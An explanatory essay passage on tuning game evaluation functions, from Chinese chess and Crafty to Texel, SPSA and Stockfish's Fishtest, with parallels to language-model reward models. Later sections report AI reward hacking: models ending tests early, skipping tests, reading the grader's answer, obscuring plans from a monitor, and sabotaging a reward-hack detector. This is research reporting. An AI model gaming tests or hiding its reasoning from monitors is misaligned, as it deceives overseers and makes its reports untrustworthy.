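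Tseng and colleagues tested all this in Chimo, a Chinese chess program that came second at the 2015 Computer Olympiad. They took a million training positions from 63,340 games between strong players. The first version had 226 features, covering the types of pieces, where they stood, and how many safe moves the rooks and knights had. Each feature had one weight for the opening and another for the endgame. The program blended the two weights gradually as pieces left the board, which avoids the sudden steps that caused problems in Berliner's backgammon program.

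Halfway through the game, each of the two weights makes up half of the blended weight. If each also receives half of the update, each contributes only a quarter of the update to the blended weight, which then moves half as far as it should. Tseng and colleagues scaled up the changes to both weights so that the blended weight moves by the full amount.

They measured playing strength in matches of 2,142 games, with the programs playing each of 1,071 opening positions from both sides. The trained weights scored 86.58% against the hand-tuned weights for the same features in the same program. Only the weights differed, so the comparison is clean, but the score partly reflects how much room for improvement the hand-tuned weights had left.

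Training also made it practical to use far more features than a person could tune. A version with 120,690 features, nearly all describing where two particular pieces stood, scored 81.65% against the trained version with 226 features. Searching deeper during training helped less. The large version trained with four-ply searches scored 51.49% against the same version trained with three-ply searches, and the one trained with five-ply searches scored 49.42% against the four-ply one.

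### Learning from verdicts

Experts also publish judgements about positions. The reference series *Chess Informant* grades positions on a seven-step scale from "White has a decisive advantage" through "even" to "Black has a decisive advantage". Gomboc, Buro and Marsland collected 649,698 of these judgements from games played between 1966 and 2002.

A program's scores and the seven grades are on different scales, so they compared only the order. Minimax search, they argued, never needs to know how much better one position is than another, only which is better. For every pair of positions, they checked whether the program and the annotators ranked the two the same way. With $S^+$ pairs in the same order, $S^-$ in the opposite order, and $m$ positions in all, the measure is Kendall's rank correlation:

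$$\tau = \frac{S^+ - S^-}{m(m-1)/2}$$

$\tau$ is Samuel's coefficient applied to positions instead of moves, except that ties stay in the denominator. The 649,698 verdicts give it about 211 billion pairs to compare. $\tau$ rose from 0.21 when the chess program Crafty searched one ply to 0.64 when it searched ten. Deeper search generally makes a program stronger, so Gomboc and colleagues took this rise as a sign that $\tau$ measures the quality of Crafty's scores.

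They then used $\tau$ to tune 11 of Crafty's weights on a sample of 32,768 positions, starting with all 11 set to 50 on a scale where a pawn is worth 100. With those starting weights, Crafty scored only 2.4% in 400 games against the standard version. After 300 rounds of adjustment it scored 51%, so tuning on the verdicts was enough to match the weights that Crafty's author, Robert Hyatt, had tuned by hand over years.

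### Rising agreement, falling strength

Gomboc and colleagues next started from Hyatt's own weights. The agreement with the annotators kept rising as the tuning continued, but the results of 60-game matches against the standard version did not:

| Rounds of tuning | Score against standard Crafty |
| --- | --- |
| 25 | 50.8% |
| 50 | 52.5% |
| 75 | 45.0% |
| 100 | 46.7% |
| 125 | 34.2% |
| 150 | 42.5% |

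In matches this short, luck easily accounts for a score of 45%, but 34.2% is more than three standard errors below an even result.

Changes to two weights had caused the damage. The weight that scales the importance of king safety rose to almost four times its original value. The weight that sets how differently the program treats its own king and the opponent's moved from −40 to below −100. Together, these changes made Crafty defend its own king too cautiously and disregard attacking the opponent's. When Gomboc and colleagues held these two weights fixed and tuned the other nine, the tuned program played about as well as the original.

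They traced the problem to the sample. It contained far more positions of some grades than of others, so the tuning could improve agreement on the common grades while worsening it on the rare ones. The verdicts also correlated strongly with whose turn it was. Of the 154,902 positions graded as winning for White, Black was to move in 153,182, because annotators tend to give their verdict just after the winning side moves. An algorithm could learn from this that having the move is a disadvantage. The tuning may have used this pattern, since a weight that distinguishes a program's own king from the opponent's is one way to make the score depend on whose turn it is.

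When the sample had equal numbers of positions for every grade and side to move, the two weights no longer drifted to extreme values together, and most match results were close to even. Gomboc and colleagues also shortened the searches in this experiment, so the balanced sample may not have been the only cause.

A different kind of disagreement arose over Crafty's penalty for positions with many blocked pawns. Hyatt had added the penalty because Crafty often played against people on the internet, and people handle such positions better than programs do. The annotators had no reason to think blocked positions bad in themselves, so tuning on their verdicts began to remove the penalty. But those verdicts describe how good a position is for a strong human player, and a program that will misplay the position may be right to avoid it.

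In the late 1980s, the developers of Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue, tuned their program on the winners' moves in 868 grandmaster games. They concluded that maximising agreement with grandmasters was "not really the same thing" as playing more strongly, and their best weights came before agreement peaked. Gomboc, Marsland and Buro (2004), in *Evaluation Function Tuning via Ordinal Correlation*, credit the observation to an account by Andreas Nowatzyk, a member of the team.

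Matching expert moves can differ from playing well for several reasons. Experts make mistakes, and Samuel acknowledged that some of his book moves were errors. There is also often more than one good move, but comparison training treats every move the expert didn't play as worse, so it lowers the scores of moves that are just as good. Marsland found in early experiments that tuning a program until the recommended moves ranked fairly high helped, but that forcing them above every alternative was counterproductive.

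Expert games also rarely show why a bad move is bad. A master who sees that taking a pawn would lose a knight leaves the pawn alone, so the position with the lost knight never appears in the records. A program's search, however, has to score thousands of such positions. Some combinations of features in Samuel's tables had never occurred even after 100,000 book positions, but the search kept reaching them. The program played erratically until it had learned from a fairly large number of games, unless he filled the gaps with estimates.

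### Reward models as comparison training

Language model developers use nearly the same method when they train a reward model on pairs of answers. The formula in section 1 that turns two scores into a predicted choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. It puts the odds that a judge prefers A to B at $e^{r(A) - r(B)}$ to 1. As in Tesauro's network, each answer gets a single score, so the model can't rank A above B, B above C and C above A, even if the judges do.

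The updates are also closely related. If the reward model were a weighted sum of features, then one training step on a pair in which the judge chose A would be

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \eta\,(1 - p)\,\big(x(A) - x(B)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size and $p$ the probability that the model had given to the judge's choice. The direction is the same as in the Chinese chess update. What differs is the factor $1-p$. If the model scored A two points below B, $p$ was 0.12 and the step is 88% of full size. If it scored A two points above B, the step is 12%. The Chinese chess rule makes a full step when the program disagrees with the expert and none when it agrees.

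The Bradley–Terry version therefore handles disagreement between judges better. If three in four judges prefer A, the best fit scores A higher by ln 3, or about 1.1 points, and training converges to that difference. The Chinese chess rule would not converge in this case. It would keep moving the weights back and forth, which is one reason to average them.

A recorded move in chess also says something about 30 or so alternatives, including terrible ones. A judge who compares two answers says something about only those two, and both usually come from a language model that already writes reasonably well. A reward model may therefore never have seen the strange answers that later training discovers, much as Samuel's tables had no entries for positions that masters avoid. (The judges may also be expressing value and not reward, with the consequences described in section 3.)

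### What a reward model's accuracy predicts

Developers commonly test a reward model much as Samuel tested his formulas, by counting how often it agrees with a set of reference choices. *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark that Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues published in 2025, gives the reward model four answers to most of its questions and checks whether the only good one gets the highest score. They found that accuracy on the benchmark was a good guide to how well a reward model picked the best of several finished answers, but a much weaker guide to the quality of a language model trained with reinforcement learning on that reward model. Reward models with low scores tended to produce poor results in training, but a high score didn't guarantee good ones. Results also suffered when the reward model and the language model had been built from different base models.

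The distinction that Gomboc and colleagues drew between order and distance partly explains this. Picking the best of several answers, like minimax search, depends only on which score is highest, while reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training extremely slow if it gives the language model's answers nearly equal scores.

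For example, suppose one reward model gives every correct answer 0.51 and every wrong one 0.49. It always ranks correct answers above wrong ones, but a language model that goes from always wrong to always right gains only 0.02. A cruder reward model gives 1 to answers it classifies as correct and 0 to the rest, and misclassifies one answer in ten. The same improvement now raises the average reward from 0.1 to 0.9, so the incentive is 40 times as strong. A training algorithm that rescales the scores can remove this difference. The cruder reward model may also cause more trouble later, if the language model learns to produce wrong answers that receive a 1 (the over-optimisation described in section 4).

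Accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes a reward model makes. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues studied five features that reward models may overvalue: length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They wrote pairs of answers that differed mainly in one of these features, and found that reward models chose the answer with more of that feature considerably more often than people did. The researchers linked this to the training data, where the chosen answers tended to have more of some of these features.

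This closely resembles what happened to Crafty's king safety. In both cases, the training data contained a regularity that had little to do with quality, and the tuning relied on it because doing so increased agreement. The repairs are similar too. Gomboc and colleagues balanced their sample, and Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the worse answer had more of the feature. The added pairs reduced the bias with little loss of accuracy on the usual benchmark, but a developer has to suspect a particular bias before constructing them.

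Gomboc and colleagues played the tuned program against the old one, saw it lose, and then looked for the cause, so they didn't have to suspect king safety beforehand. A developer who has trained a language model on a new reward model can also compare the language model with its old version, but someone has to judge which answers are better. New judges may share the biases of the old ones or disagree, as the two AI judges in section 2 did about the answers to science questions.

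## Fitting weights to results and testing every change

A programmer can label each position with the result of the game it came from, without needing an expert to judge it. A computer can then look for weights whose scores predict those labels. The labels are crude, because a player can reach a winning position and still lose. But they come from the rules of the game, and a program can produce more of them by playing.

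### Logistic regression in Othello

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on a board and turn over the enemy discs they trap. Whoever has more discs at the end wins. Michael Buro, who wrote the Othello program Logistello, introduced a standard statistical method to game programming in *Statistical Feature Combination for the Evaluation of Game Positions* (1995). Logistic regression turns the usual weighted sum of features, $f(P)$, into a probability of winning:

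$$\Pr(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f(P)}}$$

Reward models use the same curve, with the difference between two scores in place of $f(P)$. Buro chose the weights that made the recorded results most probable, counting a draw as half a win and half a loss.

Matching expert moves doesn't determine the scale of the scores. A programmer can double all the scores for one stage of the game, or add 10 to them, and the program will still choose the same moves. This causes problems when the program compares an opening position with one from much later. By contrast, a predicted 70% chance of winning means the same at every stage, and Buro considered this central to Logistello's strength.

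Buro used about 60,000 games that early versions of Logistello and another program had played over two years. The games covered all openings of seven moves, most of which favoured one side, and some contained blunders such as losing a corner for nothing. Samuel's book games had lacked bad positions of this kind. Buro couldn't rely on games between strong players because they know that corners matter and rarely give one away. The corner feature hardly varies in their games, so the regression would give it a small weight.

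But blunders also make labels wrong. If Black throws away a won game near the end, every earlier position in it is labelled a loss for Black. Buro reduced these errors by having the programs solve the game exactly from 20 moves before the end, and by using newer versions to find and correct obvious mistakes. Many games shared their early moves, so he also joined all the games into one tree and passed the results back by minimax. A position then counted as won if any recorded move from it led to a win, even in games where the player had chosen a different move.

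In matches of 200 games, the version with logistic weights scored 61.8% against a version whose formula let features interact, and 55.3% against one with weights from an older linear method. Only the first result was statistically significant by Buro's conservative test. The version with interacting features matched the logistic version when it had 50% more time. Buro reports in *Improving Heuristic Mini-Max Search by Supervised Learning* that Logistello beat the human world champion 6–0 in 1997.

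### Texel's method

A few chess programmers used logistic fitting over the next two decades. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Automated Tuning*, the method became popular after Peter Österlund explained in January 2014 how he tuned his engine, Texel.

Österlund, in *Texel's Tuning Method*, starts with 64,000 very fast games between recent versions of the engine, which he had already played to test other changes. He leaves out positions from the opening book and positions where the engine had found a forced mate, which leaves about 8.8 million. For each one, the engine runs a quiescence search and returns a score $q$ in hundredths of a pawn. A logistic curve turns this into an expected result between 0 and 1:

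$$\sigma(q) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-Kq/400}}$$

$K$ sets how steep the curve is. Österlund fitted it once, got 1.13, and never changed it again. If $R_i$ is the actual result of the game that position $i$ came from (1 for a White win, 0.5 for a draw, 0 for a loss), the average error over all $N$ positions is

$$E = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(R_i - \sigma(q_i)\big)^2$$

The tuning program adds 1 to a weight, recalculates $E$, and keeps the change if $E$ has fallen. Otherwise it tries subtracting 1. It cycles through all the weights this way until no single change lowers $E$.

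Suppose White has both bishops in some position, Black doesn't, and the engine's score is +100. Raising the weight for a pair of bishops by 20 would make it +120:

| Score | Expected result | Error if White won | Error if drawn | Error if White lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +100 | 0.657 | 0.118 | 0.025 | 0.432 |
| +120 | 0.686 | 0.099 | 0.035 | 0.470 |

The higher weight reduces the error by 0.019 if White won this game and increases it by 0.039 if White lost, so one game isn't enough to choose between the weights. Over many positions like this one, the higher weight reduces $E$ if White scored more than about 67%, which is halfway between the two predictions. A few undeserved wins hardly change White's average score over that many positions.

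Tuning about 400 weights usually took less than six hours on a 16-core computer. Because the program fits all the weights together, two features that measure nearly the same thing share the credit, unlike in Samuel's method. Österlund tested each of seven rounds of improvement with 32,000 games. Together, the seven rounds added 99.6 rating points, enough to score about 64% against the old version. He wasn't sure whether the gain came about because the method was good or because Texel's old weights had been particularly bad.

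The largest single gain, 39.4 points, came from restoring positions that Österlund had removed from the data. He had removed positions where the quiescence score differed a lot from the score of a deeper search, because he expected them to add only noise. He concluded that the engine has to score such positions all the time during a search, so it gains from scoring them correctly on average.

### The queen on b7

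Österlund's biggest worry about the method was that correlation doesn't imply causation. A feature might often be present in won games without helping anyone to win.

Some of Texel's fitted weights looked absurd. In the middle game, a white queen on b7 lowered White's score by 1.28 pawns. Österlund hadn't investigated this, but he thought the reason was that a queen that reaches b7 so early has almost always just captured a "poisoned pawn", and the opponent is about to win a pawn back.

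Suppose that 95% of queens on b7 got there this way, and that the engine overrates their positions by 135 but rates the other 5% correctly. The best single weight for the square is then about −0.95 × 135 = −128. This weight makes the scores much more accurate on average, but it makes the engine underrate the other 5% by 128. Österlund proposed adding a separate feature for poisoned pawns, so that the weight for the queen's square would no longer have to account for them.

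The labels also depend on who is playing. A king, bishop and knight can beat a lone king, but the technique is difficult. If an engine can't carry it out, it will draw every game that reaches this ending, and fitting will lower the ending's score towards a draw. The lower score makes the engine less likely to enter the ending. More games won't correct the score as long as the engine can't win them.

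Österlund expected better results for features that an engine's evaluation partly captures. An engine that rewards mobility will tend to win more often with two bishops, even if it gives no bonus for having them. After the first fit adds a bonus, the engine becomes less likely to trade a bishop, and the next set of games may show that the pair is worth even more.

### SPSA

A programmer can test a change to a weight by playing games. This works for any setting, including those that control the search, which can't be tuned using position labels. But detecting a small improvement takes a very large number of games, and an engine has hundreds of settings.

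SPSA, short for simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, changes all of them at once. The program tosses a coin for each weight $w_j$. On heads, version A gets the weight plus a small amount $c_j$, and version B gets the weight minus $c_j$. On tails it is the other way round. The two versions play a pair of games, and every weight moves slightly towards its value in the version that did better:

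$$w_j \leftarrow w_j + r\,c_j\,\delta_j\,(W - L)$$

Here $\delta_j$ is +1 for heads and −1 for tails, $W$ and $L$ are version A's wins and losses, and $r$ sets the size of the step.

For example, suppose the bishop pair has a weight of 50 with $c = 6$, and mobility has a weight of 10 with $c = 2$. The coin comes up heads for the bishops and tails for mobility, so A plays with 56 and 8, and B with 44 and 12. A wins one game and draws the other. With $r = 0.1$, the weights become 50.6 and 9.8.

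Perhaps mobility should have gone up, and A won only because of its bishops. But over thousands of pairs, a lower mobility weight is paired with a higher bishop weight about as often as with a lower one, so the effect of the bishops tends to cancel out of the mobility weight. The coin also removes the ice cream problem, because nothing about the positions can influence which version gets which weight.

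Each step takes two games, however many weights there are. Testing 400 weights separately would take at least 800. But luck in those two games moves all the weights. *Creating my first test*, a guide for contributors to the open-source chess engine Stockfish, warns that tuning many values at once produces random changes, and that values the engine rarely uses hardly move. Both $c_j$ and $r$ shrink during the run so that the weights can settle.

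Tuned values can still turn out to be worse. In the forum thread *How Do You Automatically Tune Your Evaluation Tables*, Jon Dart, who works on the chess engine Arasan, described using CLOP, another method that tunes by playing games. He tuned a few values at a time with 40,000 games or more, then played about 35,000 more to check the result. The new values failed this check fairly often.

### How Stockfish's developers accept a change

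Stockfish's developers require a check of this kind for almost every change that affects play, whether it came from SPSA or from someone's intuition. Since 2013 they have used Fishtest, a public system that plays the changed engine against the current one on volunteers' computers. By November 2026 these computers had played more than 10.3 billion games, using over 20,900 years of processor time.

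The changes developers test nowadays are usually tiny. An engine that is 2 rating points stronger than its opponent scores about 50.3%. If developers played the same large number of games for every change, they would waste most of the games on clearly bad changes. Fishtest therefore uses a sequential probability ratio test, which is updated as results come in and stops as soon as they are clear enough.

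The test compares two hypotheses. In recent short tests, $H_0$ is that the change adds nothing and $H_1$ that it adds 2 points. Each result is slightly more likely under one hypothesis than under the other, and the test adds up the logarithms of these ratios:

$$\mathrm{LLR} = \sum_{i} \ln\frac{\Pr(\text{result}_i \mid H_1)}{\Pr(\text{result}_i \mid H_0)}$$

Wins push this total up and losses push it down. The change passes if the total reaches an upper bound and fails if it reaches a lower one. The developers allow a 5% chance of passing a change when $H_0$ is true, and a 5% chance of rejecting one when $H_1$ is true, which gives bounds of

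$$\pm\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} = \pm\ln 19 \approx \pm 2.94$$

The number 19 is the ratio of 95% to 5%. Any sequence of games that ends at the upper bound is at least 19 times as likely under $H_1$ as under $H_0$. If $H_1$ is true, 95% of tests end there, so if $H_0$ is true, at most 95/19 = 5% do.

A forum user called Ajedrecista worked through an early test in the 2013 thread *Stats and bench on Stockfish development site*. The changed engine had won 8,174 games, lost 7,956 and drawn 23,688. The wins added 224.74 to the total, while the losses subtracted 219.52 and the draws subtracted 2.28, leaving 2.95, just enough to pass. The hypotheses at that stage were −1.5 and +4.5 points. Under the second stage's stricter hypotheses of 0 and +6, the same games gave −0.11, and the test would have had to continue.

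There are still two stages. In the first, each engine gets 10 seconds for the game plus a tenth of a second per move, and in the second it gets six times as much. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* describes some refinements since 2013. The computers now play games in pairs, and the test counts the five possible results of a pair, from two losses to two wins, so it needs a lot fewer games. Fishtest also uses a statistical test to find volunteers' computers whose results differ suspiciously from everyone else's.

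When Stockfish's developers released version 15 in 2022, they reported that they had tested nearly 13,000 changes and kept the best 200. About 98.5% of the changes were therefore left out, though many must have looked good to the people who proposed them.

In November 2025, for instance, a developer proposed a change to stop Stockfish from losing track of a checkmate it had already found. According to the commit message reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251101-1002* (2025), the change raised the number of mates found in 6,554 test positions from 3,337 to 3,437. It passed the short test after 134,144 games but failed the long one, with 19,423 wins and 19,519 losses. The hypotheses were gains of 0.5 and 2.5 points, so a change with no effect should fail, and the result doesn't show that this one made the engine weaker. The maintainers accepted it anyway as a bug fix. People also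 use Stockfish to analyse positions, and match results don't measure how well it does that.

A developer who simplifies the engine by removing code only has to show that it hasn't become noticeably weaker. This easier rule keeps useless terms from piling up.

### Selection on lucky results

With so many proposals, some will pass by luck. A change with no effect has a 5% chance of passing the short test and at most a 5% chance of passing the long one, so its chance of passing both is at most 1 in 400. Even if all 13,000 changes before version 15 had been worthless, and each had been tried once, only about 30 would have passed both tests. Repeated tries make a lucky pass more likely. If someone submits five worthless versions of an idea, there is a 23% chance that at least one passes the short test. Stockfish's *Fishtest faq* gives four or five tries as the limit.

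According to the same page, the estimated gains of successful changes are too high on average, because here too selection favours changes whose results were inflated by chance. Changes may also pass because they suit the set of openings used in the tests. The developers therefore occasionally play longer matches between the current engine and an older release. The gain in these matches is typically smaller than the sum of the individual estimates.

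In January 2020, one of these matches showed a loss in strength, and Joost VandeVondele, a Stockfish maintainer, removed five recent changes (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20200131-1848*, 2020). In the forum thread *Stockfish Reverts 5 Recent Patches*, Alayan Feh pointed out that all five had passed testing as gains in strength. Another user blamed people who kept testing until something passed, and a third questioned the assumption that small independent improvements add up. Whatever the cause, the developers could find the problem because they could always play another match.

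The method has worked very well. Stockfish gained 120 rating points in Fishtest's first year. It now uses a neural network as its evaluation function, and Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, is up to 44 points stronger than version 18.

### Rewards that a program can check

Developers of language models can also train on results when a program can check them. Typically, the model writes several solutions to a programming problem, and a computer runs each one against a set of tests. Each solution scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. A proof checker such as Lean can verify every step of a mathematical proof.

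Unlike the reward models, these rewards don't favor length or flattery, because the tests only run the code. But the tests cover only the cases somebody wrote down. If the only test of a sorting function gives it the list 3, 1, 2, a function that always returns 1, 2, 3 will pass.

Honest solutions can also fall short. The benchmark SWE-bench has models fix real problems in open-source software and grades the fixes with the projects' own tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers whether they would accept such fixes. Because maintainers don't always agree, METR also showed them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted, and they approved 68% of these. METR treated 68% as the highest score one could expect, so a model with 34% approval would count as having 50%. Even after this correction,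 approval averaged about 24 percentage points below the automated scores. It also seemed to be improving more slowly, although METR considers the evidence for that weaker.

### Passing the test without doing the task

Models also pass tests by cheating. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI describe two examples in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). During training on programming tasks, a reasoning model learned to end the program before all the tests had run and still get credit. It also learned to raise a signal that made the testing software skip tests. Both tricks became routine in its solutions.

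The researchers had a second model look for cheating. It caught 95% of these hacks when it could read the first model's written reasoning, and 60% when it saw only the actions. They then used the second model's verdicts to lower the first model's reward when its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. With enough training, the first model still cheated but no longer wrote down its plans. The penalty had become a proxy too, and the researchers had lost their best way of detecting the cheating.

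In June 2025, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* reported that OpenAI's model o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks. In one task that required a fast program, o3 searched the computer's memory for the answer that the grading software had already worked out, returned it, and disabled the mechanism that the grader needed to time the program properly. On a larger set of software tasks, o3 cheated in only 0.7% of attempts. METR attributed most of the difference to o3 being able to see all of the scoring code in the first set.

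### Anthropic's study of production training

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic investigated whether learning to cheat on tests only makes a model a worse programmer or also makes it behave worse elsewhere.

They started with a pretrained model and told it about ways to cheat on programming tests, either in its instructions or by training it further on invented documents describing them. They then used reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from Anthropic's production training, choosing tasks they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One trick was to exit the program with the code that signals success before any test could fail. Another was to return an object that counted as equal to whatever the test compared it with.

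As expected, the model learned to cheat. At the same point in training, it scored sharply worse on every measure of misbehaviour the researchers used, although they had never trained it to misbehave in those ways. In one evaluation, the model was a programming assistant on a safety research project and had to help write a detector for reward hacking. It tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts, and its detectors were on average only 65% as effective as a normal model's. When the researchers asked the model what its goals were, half of its answers involved reasoning about how to appear well behaved while hiding its real aims.

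Ordinary safety training, in which the model learns from people's preferences in conversations, repaired this only partly. The model then behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Three other repairs were effective:

- When the researchers prevented the cheating itself, the other misbehaviour didn't develop.
- Safety training on a wider range of situations, including work as an agent, removed much more of the misbehaviour than training on conversations alone.
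- The researchers added a line to the instructions during training which told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but the misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%. They call this inoculation prompting, and Anthropic reported that it had started to use it when training its Claude models.

The third repair is surprising because it leaves the faulty reward in place. I think Texel's queen is a useful comparison. The fit gave the square b7 a bad weight because no other feature accounted for the poisoned pawn, and that weight then distorted the scores of unrelated positions. In Anthropic's experiment, training rewarded the model for doing something it had reason to regard as forbidden, and the change spread to unrelated tasks. The extra line provides another explanation for the cheating, which is that the instructions allowed it, much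 as a feature for poisoned pawns would have provided another explanation in Texel. The comparison is loose, because nobody can point to a single weight in a language model that represents willingness to do forbidden things.

The study doesn't show how often this happens in normal training, because the researchers deliberately taught the model about the tricks and picked tasks where they worked. But the study does show that a developer who finds cheating on tests has to look for damage in behaviour that the tests don't measure.

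### Access to the referee

A chess engine can only output moves. It may exploit an evaluation function or a weakness in its opponent, but no legal move changes what counts as checkmate or alters the recorded score. The threats to Fishtest come from outside the game, from faulty computers or people who keep resubmitting the same idea until it passes. An agent that operates a computer, however, can often open the tests, change the clock or stop the grading program, because these are ordinary files and processes. METR concluded in August 2026 that agents that had misbehaved during an OpenAI evaluation seemed mainly interested in learning how their work was scored.

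Many of the repairs therefore change the computer setup and leave the reward formula alone. Developers can run the grader on a separate machine, keep some tests secret, or let the agent read the tests but not edit them. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tried some of these measures on existing programming problems whose tests had been altered to contradict the instructions. No honest solution could pass, so every pass was cheating. In one version, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. Hiding the tests almost eliminated the cheating, but the models then did worse on the original, solvable problems, where the tests had given them useful information. Making the tests read-only was a compromise. The models could learn from the tests but not rewrite them, though they could still write code that handled the tested cases specially.

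Proof checkers are the closest equivalent to the rules of chess. If the checker is sound and the model can't tamper with it, the model can't get an invalid proof accepted. But the model can still prove something other than what its developers meant. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 when both are natural numbers, so a careless translation can turn a hard problem into a trivial one. To catch this, someone has to compare the formal statement with the original problem, though they don't have to read the proof.

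## Self-play

A program that plays against itself needs neither expert games nor a stronger opponent. It can produce as many games as computing time allows and correct its evaluation as it plays. Samuel's checkers program learned most of its weights this way in the 1950s, and its learning procedure had most of the problems that later self-play programs had to solve.

### Alpha and Beta

Samuel had the program act as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for the whole game. When the game ended, a neutral part of the program decided which player had won or stood better. If it was Alpha, Beta copied Alpha's weights. If it was Beta, Alpha got a black mark, and after three of these the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero. Samuel added this step because Alpha could get stuck with weights that no small change would improve,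 even though much better ones existed.

Alpha's adjustments during the game relied on search. At each turn, Alpha compared the score it had saved for the position one turn earlier with the score that minimax search returned for the present position. Samuel called the difference delta:

$$\Delta = \text{backed-up score now} - \text{saved score from the turn before}$$

If delta was positive, the earlier score was probably too low, so features that had counted in Alpha's favour needed more weight and those that had counted against it needed less. The reverse applied if delta was negative.

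For each feature, the program kept a running correlation $C$ between the sign of the feature's contribution and the sign of delta:

$$C_{\text{new}} = C_{\text{old}} + \frac{\pm 1 - C_{\text{old}}}{N}$$

The program used +1 if the signs agreed and −1 if they didn't. $N$ started at 16 and rose in steps to 256 as the program gained experience with the feature. The feature with the largest correlation got a fixed maximum weight. If its correlation was between $n$ and $n+1$ times that of another feature, its weight was $2^n$ times the other's.

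This meant that a single move could change the weights sharply. If mobility has a correlation of 0.6 and control of the centre has 0.2, the ratio is 3 and mobility counts 8 times as much. One more agreement raises the second correlation to 0.2 + 0.8/16 = 0.25. The ratio falls to 2.4, so mobility counts only 4 times as much, and the centre's weight relative to mobility has doubled.

### Samuel's repairs

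Early on, the weights oscillated. The program was comparing a score from its old weights with a score from its new ones, so delta partly measured the change in the weights. Samuel fixed this by having Alpha recalculate the saved score after each adjustment. New features could also start with a correlation of +1 or −1 after a single move, so he treated each one as if it had already been in use for some time with a correlation of zero.

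Learning was erratic. Alpha started a series of 28 games with 16 equally weighted features, winning 16 games and losing 12. At least 20 different features had the largest weight at some point, and two of them later had the largest weight again, but with the opposite sign.

Samuel found that the opponent's bad play misled Alpha. If Beta gave away a piece, delta was positive, and Alpha credited whatever features its position happened to have. He therefore weakened the updates when delta was positive by having Alpha adjust only the features whose contributions had the opposite sign from its overall score, such as those that had counted against it in a position it had scored as good. When delta was negative, Alpha still adjusted all the features that had contributed.

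New features had also been entering the formula about once every 8 moves and often became dominant on very little evidence, so Samuel slowed this to once every 32. Alpha ignored small deltas, so it learned nothing from the quiet moves that prepared a capture and gave all the credit to the position just before the capture. Samuel extended the comparison over more moves until delta was large enough to count. He also required Alpha to win a majority of games before Beta adopted its weights, because a single win might be luck.

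In the next 28 games, Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. Samuel took this as a sign of more stable learning, but warned that the two series weren't strictly comparable. Beta adopted Alpha's weights less often in the second series, partly because of the new majority rule and partly because a programming error had disabled adoption for some of the tests. Alpha was therefore often playing an opponent that had stopped improving. Alpha had also started the second series with features Samuel picked using the results of the first.

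Samuel stopped unfinished games at 70 moves and had the program decide the result by evaluating the position. The games in the first series averaged 68 moves, so most of them probably ended this way rather than under the rules of checkers.

### Agreement is not enough

Alpha's updates only made earlier scores agree better with later ones. The useless formula in Samuel's footnote (section 3) counts the squares on the board, so its delta would always be zero.

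The fixed piece term rules this formula out by giving Alpha something to predict. If a piece is worth 100 and the search shows that Alpha is about to win one, delta is +100. Counting squares doesn't reduce delta, but a feature that tends to be high just before Alpha wins a piece does. If that feature added 40 to the earlier score and adds nothing to the later one, delta falls to 60. Alpha therefore learns to use the adjustable weights to predict gains and losses of pieces.

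But pieces are only a proxy for winning. If a player gives up a piece and wins the game 30 moves later, Alpha treats the sacrifice as a mistake unless its search can see the win. (When the search did find an almost certain win or loss, Samuel made the update four times as strong.)

### Temporal-difference learning

In 1988 the computer scientist Richard Sutton developed Samuel's idea into a general method called temporal-difference learning. It adjusts each estimate so that it agrees better with later estimates and with the final outcome. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, gives the update after move $t$ as

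$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

Here $Y_t$ is the program's estimate of the result at move $t$, and $\alpha$ is a small step size. The gradient $\nabla_w Y_k$ gives the direction to move the weights to raise the estimate for position $k$. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much each change in the estimate, $Y_{t+1} - Y_t$, also corrects the estimates for earlier positions. At the end of the game, the actual result $z$ replaces $Y_{t+1}$.

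As an example, take a game with three positions that the program wins, so $z = 1$. Each position has its own estimate, which the program can adjust separately, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The estimates change by these amounts:

| Position | Estimated chance of winning | Change with λ = 0 | Change with λ = 0.7 | Change with λ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.50 | +0.010 | +0.025 | +0.050 |
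| Second | 0.60 | −0.020 | +0.022 | +0.040 |
| Third | 0.40 | +0.060 | +0.060 | +0.060 |

With $\lambda = 1$, every estimate moves a tenth of the way towards the result, so the method resembles Österlund's fitting to game results. With $\lambda = 0$, the win directly changes only the last position's estimate. The second position's estimate falls because the third's was lower. Over many games, the result still affects earlier positions, since a higher estimate for the third position later raises the second's.

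Using the game's actual result also solves the problem in Samuel's footnote. If a program estimates 0.5 for every position, its estimates are consistent throughout the game, but they differ from the final result by 0.5 whoever wins.

### TD-Gammon

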